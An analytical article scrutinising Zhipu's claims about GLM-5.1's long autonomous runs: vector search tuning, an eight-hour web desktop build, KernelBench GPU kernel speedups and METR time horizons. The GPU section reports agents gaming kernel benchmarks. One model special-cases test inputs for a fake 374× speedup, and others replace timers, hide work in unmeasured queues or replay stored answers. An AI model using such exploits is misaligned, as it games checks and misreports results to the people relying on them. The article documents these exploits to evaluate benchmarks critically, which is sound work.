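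### Familiar techniques on an old dataset

Engineers already knew every technique in the table. *Survey of vector database management systems* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2024) reports that research on similarity search goes back more than half a century and that over 20 commercial vector databases were on the market when it was written. Zhipu lists IVF and vector quantisation among what a model has to know for this task. Zvec combines coarse scoring with reranking on the original vectors. VAST Data, a storage company, describes a commercial database that arranges its clusters in several levels, much like GLM-5.1's super-clusters.

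Even a programmer who knows all these methods has to pick the right one for the current bottleneck, implement it without errors and fit it to the others, so the run wasn't trivial. But GLM-5.1 could draw on a large public literature, and the run is evidence of skilled engineering more than invention. A problem where the next method hasn't already been published would be a harder test of the plateau claim.

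The 21,472 QPS result is also not a meaningful record unless the hardware is known, and neither Zhipu's launch statement nor Lushbinary's article names the processor. In a Hacker News discussion of Zvec, the commenter ashvardanian wrote that 100,000 QPS was "easily achievable in 2023" on a large two-processor server, with collections at least a hundred times the size of SIFT-1M. This is one engineer's remark and it gives no recall figure, but it shows that a QPS number conveys little on its own.

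The dataset is dated too. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing benchmark datasets no longer represent what people use vector search for. Zilliz makes the same complaint about SIFT, because modern vectors have 768 to 3,072 numbers, 6 to 24 times as many as SIFT's. In 8-bit form, all of SIFT-1M takes up 128 megabytes, which fits in the cache of some large server processors. Settings that GLM-5.1 tuned for this dataset may work poorly on a modern one, although the same loop could tune them again.

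### This was not the eight-hour run

Zhipu's launch statement gives no run time for the 655 iterations on the database, although it introduces all its examples as results of GLM-5.1's "8-hour work". The eight-hour figure is for the Linux-style desktop, which took a little over 1,200 steps. The GPU test ran for more than 24 hours.

Eight hours would have been very tight, leaving 44 seconds per iteration, or less than five seconds per tool call, for the model to think, write code, compile it, load a million vectors and run the benchmark. At a more comfortable five minutes per iteration, the run would have taken about 55 hours.

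## Eight hours building a desktop without a score

The eight-hour figure comes from a run in which Zhipu gave GLM-5.1 one instruction, to build a Linux-style desktop environment as a web application. The model built a desktop with windows, a taskbar and a set of small programs. According to Novita AI, a company that hosts the model, GLM-5.1 had no starter code, design mockup or human feedback during the run.

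After each round of work, the harness had the model review what it had built, find what was missing or broken, and continue. After eight hours, the desktop had a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor, a calculator and games. Novita AI, retelling Zhipu's own blog post, reports that the styling became more polished with each round.

### A web page or a complete system

Zhipu's launch statement, *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, contains a noticeably different description:

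| | Blog post, as retold by Novita AI and others | Launch statement |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Linux-style desktop as a web application | "Fully functional Linux desktop system" |
| Starting point | One prompt, no mockups | An architecture blueprint drawn up that day |
| Contents | File browser, terminal, text editor, system monitor, calculator, games | Window manager, status bar, applications, VPN manager, Chinese fonts, game library |
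| Steps | Not given | More than 1,200 |
| First meaningful result | Not given | After 20 minutes |
| Human equivalent | Not given | A week's work for four developers |

In its developer documentation, Zhipu also writes of a "complete Linux desktop system" and doesn't mention a web application.

These would be very different achievements. A real Linux desktop has to start and stop programs, handle the user's files and work with the computer's hardware, while a web page only has to look as if it does. For example, its terminal can recognise a dozen commands and apply them to made-up files. An ordinary web page can't open a VPN (an encrypted connection to another network) or read the computer's overall processor load, so the VPN manager and system monitor in a web version must have either relied on a separate server program or only imitated these functions.

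The web application is the more likely version because it matches the prompt. Both descriptions give the same length and the same review loop, so they probably refer to one run. GMI Cloud's *We Built a 3D Space Game with GLM-5.1* merges them into a single prompt followed by more than 1,200 steps. But the lists of contents barely overlap, and a VPN manager makes more sense on a real machine, so there may have been two runs.

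How much the model planned for itself depends on the blueprint, which Zhipu hasn't published. If the blueprint listed a window manager, a status bar and a VPN manager, the model only had to work through a checklist. Novita AI writes that the model "decided the whole roadmap itself", which would be much harder and could be true only if the blueprint was very sketchy.

### Commits, tests and a 4.8-megabyte file

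The first meaningful result came twenty minutes into the eight-hour run, and the demonstration is interesting mainly for what the model did with the remaining time, about 96% of the total. Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 Built a Full Linux Desktop in 8 Hours* (2026) describes a basic taskbar, then the main applications and windows that users can drag and resize, and finally games and polish. It gives no times or source for these stages, so they don't show when useful progress ended.

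Zhipu's own evidence is a video of the model's commits (saved sets of code changes), each of which Zhipu describes as a substantial development of the system. The video can show that the model was still changing code late in the run, but not whether the desktop was getting better.

Zhipu also reports that the model wrote some regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and that its code passed them. Writing these tests is good practice, but if the model's code handles a window incorrectly, its test can contain the same error. Zhipu says no person tested or reviewed the code during the run.

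The launch statement also mentions a 4.8-megabyte supporting file without explaining what is in it. If the file were all code written by the model, at roughly four bytes per token, the model would have needed to write 1.2 million tokens, or about 42 per second for eight hours, with no time left for reasoning or testing. The file more likely includes fonts, images or existing code libraries. A Chinese font alone can take up several megabytes.

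Nothing published supports the comparison with four developers. The true figure would depend heavily on how much of the desktop works, because a VPN panel whose switch does nothing might take an afternoon, while a working VPN manager could take weeks. A human team could also start from existing code, since web desktops such as OS.js have been available for years.

### How the model could judge its own work

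In the vector database run, GLM-5.1 could see from a benchmark after every iteration whether the program had become faster. There is no such score for a desktop, so if the agent adds a calculator, changes the colour of the taskbar and makes windows snap to the edge of the screen, it has to decide for itself whether each change helped and whether it should have fixed a broken text editor first.

An example shows how much depends on that judgment. Say an agent proposes 100 changes, half of which would improve the desktop by one point and half of which would make it worse by one point. The agent keeps the changes it believes are improvements.

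| Share of changes judged correctly | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 50% (guessing) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The agent keeps 50 changes in every case, so a video of its commits would look equally busy whether the desktop improved by 50 points or not at all.

Completeness and usability are relatively easy for the agent to judge. For completeness, it can compare its list of applications with those on a typical desktop. For usability, it can load the page in an automated browser, click a button and check whether a window opens.

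Appearance is the hardest thing for GLM-5.1 to judge, because the model accepts only text as input. It can read the code and calculate that two windows overlap, but it can't look at a screenshot and notice that the icons are ugly. In *GLM-5.2 vs Claude Opus*, Whitford (2026) found the same limit in the next model after giving GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt for a 3D platform game. Opus, which could check its own visual output, produced the cleaner and more correct game. GLM-5.2 is also text-only and couldn't do that check.

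A second model could have described screenshots to GLM-5.1, since VentureBeat reports that Zhipu's coding subscriptions include a tool for analysing images. None of the accounts mentions such a tool in the desktop run, so we don't know whether part of the "self-review" came from another model or GLM-5.1 polished the styling without any visual feedback.

The eight-hour demonstration depends on self-evaluation, the ability Zhipu itself considers least developed. In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Zhipu writes that this task had the weakest feedback of the three and that the area is the one "most in need of breakthroughs". It credits the model with only "preliminary" self-assessment and ranks reliable self-evaluation above the other remaining difficulties.

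### Who kept the run going?

Agents often declare a job finished when it isn't. Zhipu says most models given this task produce a taskbar and one or two placeholder windows, then stop. GLM-5.1 might have done the same without the review loop, which gave it more work whenever a round ended.

The number of rounds would help show whether the persistence came mostly from the model or from the harness, but Zhipu doesn't give it. Suppose a round ended whenever the model treated the task as finished. If the 1,200 steps were split into 30 rounds of 40, the harness had to prompt the model to continue 29 times, and most of the persistence came from the harness. If there were only three rounds of 400 steps, the model kept going largely on its own.

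It is also unclear why the run ended. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* describes a model that keeps cycling until it judges the task complete, but Zhipu says the desktop run lasted "exactly 8 hours", which sounds more like a time limit. If so, the eight hours reflect when Zhipu chose to stop the run, and the model might have continued for twelve hours or run out of useful work after three.

The comparison with other models has a similar weakness. Lushbinary writes that most models give up quickly "in a single run", whereas GLM-5.1 had the loop. It also claims that only GLM-5.1 stays productive for the full eight hours inside such a loop, but cites no run by any other model. A proper test would need at least four runs, with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 each working with and without the loop. The harness would deserve most of the credit if GLM-5 also built a rich desktop with the loop, while the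 new model would deserve it if GLM-5 made only trivial changes in eight hours.

The loop can't explain everything, because the harness, as Novita AI describes it, prompted the model to look for problems without specifying which ones. If the calculator and the games came from later rounds, the model still had to come up with them (or find them in the blueprint) and build them without breaking the rest.

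Zhipu published the model's weights but not this harness. Anyone can write a similar loop in a few lines, but the exact wording of the review instruction could matter a lot. For example, "continue if anything is missing" makes it easier for the model to stop than "list ten things to improve" does.

### Objections on release day

Readers raised several of these points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The commenter gavinray called the claim of an eight-hour Linux desktop "disingenuous" because the product was a browser page. The same commenter quoted Zhipu's claim of "50 applications from scratch" and suspected that many of them, including the web browser, were iframes. An iframe displays one web page inside another, so a programmer can make a "browser" from an address bar and an iframe in a few lines of code.

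That suspicion is reasonable, because fifty applications in eight hours would leave less than ten minutes, or about 24 steps, for each. That is enough for a calculator but far too little for a real web browser. An iframe is the normal way to show a website inside a web page, so using one isn't cheating in itself, but it makes the number of applications a poor measure of the work. Anyone with the source code could settle the question in minutes by searching for iframes.

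In a fuller copy of the thread, one reader replied that a real desktop environment would have been more interesting than "only a replica", even if the attempt had failed. Another called the demonstration "a big claim without the source and prompting". A commenter named tgtweak asked Zhipu to share the harness, but nobody answered, and the replies to gavinray don't include one from the company either.

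### Builds by outsiders

No outsider appears to have published a repeat of the eight-hour run. The nearest attempts differ in the model, the task or the amount of human help.

GMI Cloud, another hosting company, asked GLM-5.1 to build a browser space game in which the planets were companies that run AI models. The game had flight controls, lasers and explosions. This supports the claim that the model can turn one goal into a working web application, but it isn't evidence that the model can usefully review its own work for hours.

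In digifella's *GLM-5.2 AI Coding Model Evaluation* (2026), an informal set of tests, the later GLM-5.2 built a "Browser OS" with an unusual rotating display of windows. In another test, the model's first website for a watch company was flawed, but after a person's negative feedback it produced a much better one with 3D watches and moving second hands. Feedback didn't always work, though. In a simulation of a 3D printer, GLM-5.2 repeatedly failed to make the plastic visible, a fault a person would notice at a glance.

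In a post collected on Backlist, Zixuan Li of Zhipu gave scores for app development, which he described as a demanding long-horizon task. GLM-5.1 scored 21 out of 70, GLM-5.2 scored 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 56. Li didn't explain the tasks or the scoring in the post, and Zhipu had a newer model to promote. Still, 30% is a modest result for a model that had supposedly done a week's work for a four-person team overnight, which suggests that the desktop was one of GLM-5.1's better results.

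### Three million lines in a week

In a much larger experiment in early 2026, the company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spend a week building a web browser. According to The Decoder, the agents wrote more than three million lines of Rust code.

The Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses software quality, placed the result in the bottom 5% of the systems it had evaluated. The Decoder describes the code as nearly unmaintainable.

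Three million lines in a week is about five lines per second. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need 10,000 hours to read them all, or about five years of full-time work. A large line count can even be a sign of poor quality. If agents unaware of each other's work write the same function ten times, the program gets longer without doing anything more, and any later fix has to be made in all ten copies.

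The comparison with GLM-5.1 has limits. One agent working for eight hours has fewer coordination problems than hundreds working for a week, and a desktop in a web page is far simpler than a browser. A maintainability rating also doesn't measure whether the program works.

Badly structured code can hurt a long autonomous run before any person reads it, because the agent has to build on its own earlier work. If every application in the desktop has its own code for dragging windows, the agent has to fix the same fault in each one and may spend its later hours on repairs.

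Like Cursor's three million lines of code, the 1,200 steps, the long series of commits and the 4.8-megabyte file measure how much the agent did. Outsiders inspected Cursor's code and found serious problems, but they can't inspect the code for GLM-5.1's desktop until Zhipu releases it.

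## GPU kernels: four models under the same budget

Zhipu gave other models the same budget as GLM-5.1 in only one of its three demonstrations, the GPU test. Four models each tried to speed up the same 50 machine-learning programs, with the same limit on the number of steps. GLM-5.1 finished well ahead of its predecessor, GLM-5, but behind Claude Opus 4.6.

### Fifty programs to speed up

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, usually as thousands of threads doing the same calculation on different data. A machine-learning model is a long chain of these calculations. PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to write such models, normally starts a separate kernel for each step in its default mode, called eager mode.

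Eager mode can waste a lot of time moving data. Suppose a program multiplies 100 million numbers by a constant, adds another constant and then replaces negative results with zero. At four bytes each, the numbers take up 400 megabytes. Three separate kernels each read and write all of them, which moves 2.4 gigabytes, while one kernel that does all three steps moves only 0.8. The single kernel gives the same answers and is three times as fast if memory speed is the bottleneck. This is called *fusion*, and PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, does some of it automatically.

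Zhipu used KernelBench, a benchmark introduced by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues in 2025. Its 250 problems come in three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and complete models taken from popular code repositories. Zhipu used Level 3, whose 50 models include the image-recognition networks MobileNet and VGG and the text model MiniGPT. The agent receives the PyTorch code and has to return a faster version with matching outputs.

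VentureBeat reports that each problem ran in its own isolated container with one Nvidia H100 chip and a limit of 1,200 tool-use turns. According to Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026), outputs could differ from the correct value by at most 0.0001 plus 0.01% of that value, so if the correct value was 2, the output could be off by up to 0.0003.

Zhipu writes in *GLM-5.1 Open Source* that GLM-5.1 worked for more than 24 hours, but doesn't say whether that was the time for each problem or for all 50. It was probably the time for each problem, with the 50 running in parallel. Using all 1,200 turns on a problem in 24 hours would leave 72 seconds per turn, enough to write, compile and time a kernel. Running all 50 problems one after another in that time would leave less than 1.5 seconds per turn.

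### Where the four models finished

| Model or compiler | Average speedup | Time for a job that took 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile, default setting | 1.15× | 87 seconds |
| torch.compile, strongest setting | 1.49× | 67 seconds |
| GLM-5 | 2.6× | 38 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8× | 36 seconds |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6× | 28 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2× | 24 seconds |

The averages are geometric means. For two problems, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the speedups. If an agent makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like progress, but the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, or no change overall. For 50 problems, it is the fiftieth root of the product, so a single very large speedup has little effect.

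GLM-5 improved quickly but levelled off early. Opus 4.5 kept improving somewhat longer before its gains tapered off. GLM-5.1 was still making useful progress after 1,000 turns, and Opus 4.6 was still improving when its turns ran out.

This comparison is Zhipu's best evidence against an early plateau, because GLM-5 had the same number of turns and stalled. The two models have the same size and design, so if Zhipu used the same harness for both, further training must explain GLM-5.1's 38% lead.

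Opus 4.6 beat GLM-5.1 by 17% in the same test of sustained work, and a longer run might have widened the gap. The text of Zhipu's launch statement compares GLM-5.1's 3.6× with the results for the compiler and GLM-5 but omits Opus 4.6's 4.2×, which appears in a company chart that The Decoder reproduced. Anthropic had already delayed the plateau at least as well as Zhipu did, and it improved more between versions, with Opus 4.6 scoring 50% higher than Opus 4.5.

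An equal number of turns isn't quite an equal budget, because one model may reason much longer than another before each tool call. The accounts of the test give no token counts or costs.

### What an average curve hides

The average can keep rising after most of the runs have stalled. Suppose that after turn 1,000 GLM-5.1 made five of the 50 programs 50% faster and improved none of the others. The average would rise from 3.46× to 3.60×, and the curve would show late progress even though 45 runs had stalled. VentureBeat's phrase "well past 1,000" turns can also refer to no more than the last 200. Curves for the individual problems would show how common late gains were.

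They would also help show whether GLM-5.1 changed its methods. Zhipu says the model wrote its own kernels, used fusion, kept blocks of data in the chip's fast memory for reuse, and used CUDA Graphs, which start a whole sequence of kernels with one command. But Zhipu doesn't say when the model adopted each technique or what it had tried before. The test therefore supports the claim that GLM-5.1 keeps improving for longer than GLM-5, but provides little evidence about whether it does so by revising its strategy.

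Kernel work also suits this kind of loop unusually well because, after every change, the agent can check the kernel's output against a correct answer and measure its running time in microseconds. The result is therefore weak evidence about performance on tasks without a score, such as the desktop task.

### How a speed score can rise without a better kernel

An agent can raise its score by exploiting the test instead of improving the program. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 did this with ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected inputs of the test's size and returned them unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374×.

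Other exploits target how the benchmark stores answers. *KernelBench* originally had a bug, described in *Kevin* (2025), that let a kernel reuse the memory where the reference program had just left the correct output, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could still pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a more extreme version, in which the kernel does nothing.

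Such exploits are common enough to distort a comparison. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common types were:

| Exploit | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers, then converting the result back | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions so that they report shorter times | 3.3% |
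| Moving work to a queue that the timer doesn't measure | 2.5% |
| Saving answers during the correctness check and replaying them during timing | 1.6% |

Zhipu checked correctness and speed in separate CUDA contexts, which are workspaces on the chip that normally don't share memory. This should make it much harder to reuse a stored answer. Zhipu also capped the speedup on any problem at 50×. Raising one problem from 1× to 50× would lift the average over 50 problems by only 8%, but five such results would lift it by 48%, more than GLM-5.1's lead over GLM-5, so the code still needs to be checked.

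### Two AI models did the audit

VentureBeat writes that all the solutions were "independently audited". Lushbinary names the auditors as two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Zhipu ran the test itself, and neither account mentions an outside organisation, so Zhipu almost certainly ran the audit too, and it was independent only in that other companies had made the models.

Opus 4.6 was both a tested model and one of the two auditors, so it checked its own kernels as well as the other models'. To limit any bias, Zhipu used the lower speedup from the two audits. A lenient audit by Opus therefore couldn't raise a score that GPT-5.4 had reduced.

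The auditors checked that the code didn't exploit the benchmark, that it worked on arbitrary new inputs, and that all the computation stayed in the GPU's default queue. These conditions would exclude the ReLU shortcut and the hidden queue. Nobody has published how many kernels failed or how often the auditors were wrong.

AI auditors make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review 453 kernels that had already passed stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six, but the researchers read the code and found that two of those were legitimate. This check doesn't show how many exploits both models missed.

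### A baseline that is too slow

A speedup also depends on the speed of the original program, and an audit of the new code won't reveal a weak baseline. Modern Nvidia chips contain *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply matrices quickly. PyTorch can use them with ordinary 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs slightly and takes one line of code to turn on. If the baseline runs without TF32, an agent can get a large speedup just by using it.

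Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on all 250 problems, first under the usual rules and then with TF32 enabled in the baseline and more varied test inputs. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On the problems with short sequences of operations, the new baseline alone cut its speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the more varied inputs lowered it by only another 0.03.

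The same correction does not apply to GLM-5.1's 3.6×, because the tests differed. Zhang and colleagues had the seven models write their kernels without running them, and kept the fastest correct version out of five. Zhipu's agents had up to 1,200 turns to test and revise. Zhipu's error limit was ten times as strict, so it may have rejected some kernels that used TF32. Real improvements are also possible. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch already uses tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 still reached 1.63× on the short sequences.

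Still, it isn't clear from any account of Zhipu's test whether the baseline used TF32. This uncertainty affects the comparison with the compiler most, because torch.compile doesn't turn on TF32 by itself, while an agent can. It affects the ranking of the four models less, since they all had the same baseline.

Small inputs can inflate a speedup too. *Kevin* found that many KernelBench tasks used so little data that starting the kernels took up much of the run time. If a program spends 200 microseconds calculating and 500 waiting for kernels to start, removing the wait makes it 3.5 times as fast. With 100 times as much calculation, the same change saves only about 2% of the run time. But the compiler's strongest setting also uses CUDA Graphs to cut this wait, so small inputs probably explain little of the gap between 1.49× and 3.6×.

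Speed measurements also leave out memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than the PyTorch versions, which could make a faster kernel unusable on a chip whose memory is already nearly full.

A company that only wants its model to run faster may not care whether the agent wrote a new kernel or called an existing one. But *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend chips, forbids submissions from handing the work to existing library code. Zhipu, by contrast, lists the use of cuBLASLt, Nvidia's matrix library, among GLM-5.1's achievements. Using the library is good engineering, but some of the speed comes from the work of Nvidia's programmers.

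### Longer kernel runs since April

A rival company has since published a result that supports GLM-5.1's ability in this area. Alibaba had its model Qwen3.7-Max optimise an attention kernel, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, for Alibaba's own AI chip. As The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* reports, the model made 1,158 tool calls and reached a tenfold speedup. Other models worked in the same set-up:

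| Model | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10× |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.3× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.3× |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.1× |

Alibaba had no reason to favor GLM-5.1, so its second place is more convincing here than it would be in another test by Zhipu. Alibaba says its own model's training data didn't cover the chip and that the model received no hardware documentation, so the result suggests that GLM-5.1's skill isn't limited to familiar Nvidia hardware. But this is only one task. The article gives no running time for GLM-5.1, and some of the models ended their sessions early.

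In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar test when it announced its model Kimi K3. Each model had up to 24 hours to work on four kernel tasks (Kimi, 2026), though Moonshot doesn't say how much of that time K3 used. K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5 and substantially better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Most models took small shortcuts in precision, which Moonshot accepted because the results stayed within the permitted error. Moonshot also reports a single 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip.

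Run times have since grown much longer. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of agents using Claude Opus 5.5 worked on an attention kernel for 186 hours, which cost about $3,000. The team completed only 73 iterations, about one every two and a half hours, so a long run time doesn't necessarily mean many rounds of testing. The researchers present the run as a case study because they did it only once.

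A shorter run shows an agent changing its method much more clearly. In *JustGoal* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 worked without intervention for 8.9 hours on a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to ordinary attention. It had to beat an expert contest kernel, which it could run but not read. After 1.3 hours, its own kernel took 165 microseconds. Nearly three more hours reduced that only to 153.8 microseconds.

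At 4.2 hours, the agent concluded that its approach was close to the limit set by the chip's shared memory, and it moved the main calculation to a newer type of tensor core instruction. The first version took 235 microseconds, 53% longer than the one it replaced. The agent kept working on it and passed the expert kernel at 6.2 hours. The prompt didn't name a profiler or divide the work into stages, so the decision to switch came from the model.

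## What the eight-hour figure measures

Claude Fable 5.1's kernel run lasted 8.9 hours and GLM-5.1's desktop run lasted eight. Both figures measure how long the model ran. The METR leaderboard that Zhipu cites for its eight-hour claim instead uses time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people.

### How METR finds a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people finish in 4 and 16 hours counts as eight hours. In a real example from the blog emptysqua.re, a specialist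 takes about eight hours to speed up a particular Python program with a graphics chip.

METR then runs the model six times on each of the same tasks, with a limit on tokens and time. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures:

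p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect as lengthening it from four to eight. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so METR takes the horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

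Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and β is 0.8. For an eight-hour task, log₂ 1 is 0 and log₂ 8 is 3, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.4)), or about 8%.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 69% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 31% |
| 4 hours | 17% |
| 8 hours | 8% |

The formula doesn't include the agent's run time. This model could issue tool calls for eight hours on every eight-hour task and still fail eleven times out of twelve.

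More time lets an agent try again, but that helps only on tasks it sometimes solves, and it still has to recognise which attempt worked. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Twelve attempts with about an 8% chance each would give about a 65% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but failures are not that random. If changing methods lets GLM-5.1 solve tasks that other models always fail, its horizon should be longer too, and METR's test could detect that.

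### Long runs on short tasks, and the reverse

METR writes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person eight hours in 96 minutes. A model could therefore have an eight-hour horizon without ever running for eight hours.

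The two measures can be far apart, as they are for two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had worked on one task for about seven hours, and later that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked for more than 30. METR (2026) put Opus 4's horizon at 101 minutes when it announced a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1. Its figure for Sonnet 4.5, on the older task set, was 122 minutes. The run time was about 4 times the horizon for Opus 4 and about 15 times for Sonnet 4.5.

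Zhipu claims that GLM-5.1 did about 160 hours of human work in eight hours when it built the desktop. Even if that estimate were right, it wouldn't give the model a 160-hour time horizon, because METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By that rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task. A calculator, a text editor and a few games are largely separate jobs, which is why four people could share them, so much of the desktop might count as a collection of tasks of a few hours each.

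The vector database run is closer to what METR means by a long task, since each improvement exposed the next bottleneck. But nobody has timed a programmer on it. A time horizon also requires a success rate over many tasks, which one successful run can't provide.

### METR's page has no figure for GLM-5.1

In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Zhipu claims that, by METR's criteria, GLM-5.1 is the only open-source model that can keep working for eight hours. It adds that few other models besides Claude Opus 4.6 can do this.

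METR's page has no such criterion. On it, METR answers "No" to the question of whether a time horizon is the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

The page also has no result for GLM-5.1 or any other GLM model. Its update log runs from March 2025 to 8 May 2026, a month after GLM-5.1 came out. The open-weight models on it are DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, reports that 8 May was still the last update as of 6 October.

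Zhipu could not have taken an eight-hour figure for GLM-5.1 from METR's leaderboard, because the model isn't listed there. Its absence doesn't count against the model, since METR warns that it has limited capacity and skips many releases.

Metavert lists METR's horizons for recent models, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% figures. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each model's two horizons.

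| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours | 65% |

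Among the listed models that came out before GLM-5.1, only Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon above eight hours, which is probably why Zhipu names it. If Zhipu had compared run times, it would have had to mention Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours as well. The most likely explanation is that Zhipu compared GLM-5.1's run time with the other models' horizons from METR.

Zhipu may instead have run its own METR-style test. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results but keeps some tasks private, so an outside company would have to use a partial or substitute set. For the result to be credible, Zhipu would need to publish the list of tasks, how long humans took to complete them and the success rates, and it published none of these.

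It could also have inferred the horizon from other benchmarks, but SWE-Bench Pro scores are weak evidence that GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 have similar horizons. VentureBeat reports that GLM-5.1 scored about one point higher than Opus 4.6 on that benchmark. However, CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found the later GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had created itself, so GLM-5.1 is probably less capable too.

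METR could settle the matter by testing GLM-5.1. It says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and, for an open model, requires a host that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data.

### From 20 steps to 1,700

Lou says agents went from about 20 steps at the end of 2025 to 1,700 with GLM-5.1, which would be an 85-fold increase in a few months. In the same post, which VentureBeat quotes, Lou calls autonomous work time perhaps "the most important curve after scaling laws", and so seems to treat steps and time as the same thing.

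Lou doesn't define a step. The vector database run had either 655 steps or more than 6,000, depending on whether a step is an iteration or a tool call. The desktop run had just over 1,200, so the figure of 1,700 matches neither demonstration.

The starting point of 20 is even harder to accept. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and METR estimates that it succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take people five hours. An agent could hardly inspect, write, test and repair that much code in 20 tool calls. Lou may have been thinking of typical use rather than the best agents.

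The step count also depends on the harness. Editing a file, building the program and running the tests is logged as one step if the harness lets the model do all three in one command, but as three steps if each requires a separate call.

The length of a run depends on the task and the server. An agent that waits five minutes for a test after every change takes only 96 steps in eight hours. GLM-5.1's desktop run averaged 24 seconds per step. If half of that time went to generating text, doubling the server's generation speed would have cut the run from eight hours to six, with the same result. METR doesn't report how long its agents take, because the time varies so much with the provider and the set-up.

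More steps can even be a sign of weakness, since a model that makes more mistakes needs more repairs. A high count is informative only if the agent also finishes the task. An agent that had to get all 1,700 steps right would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to succeed half the time. No current agent is likely to be that reliable, so success after 1,700 steps would be good evidence that the agent notices and repairs its errors. Lou's post, however, doesn't include a success rate.

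### How precise METR's hours are

Even a measured eight-hour time horizon would have been imprecise in April. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these, and the other 26 have estimated times. METR also warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

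In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, for the same reasons. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after correcting a mistake in its analysis.

Errors in the human times make any one model's horizon less trustworthy than the trend across models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an eight-hour horizon could really be as short as 3.5 hours or as long as 18. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

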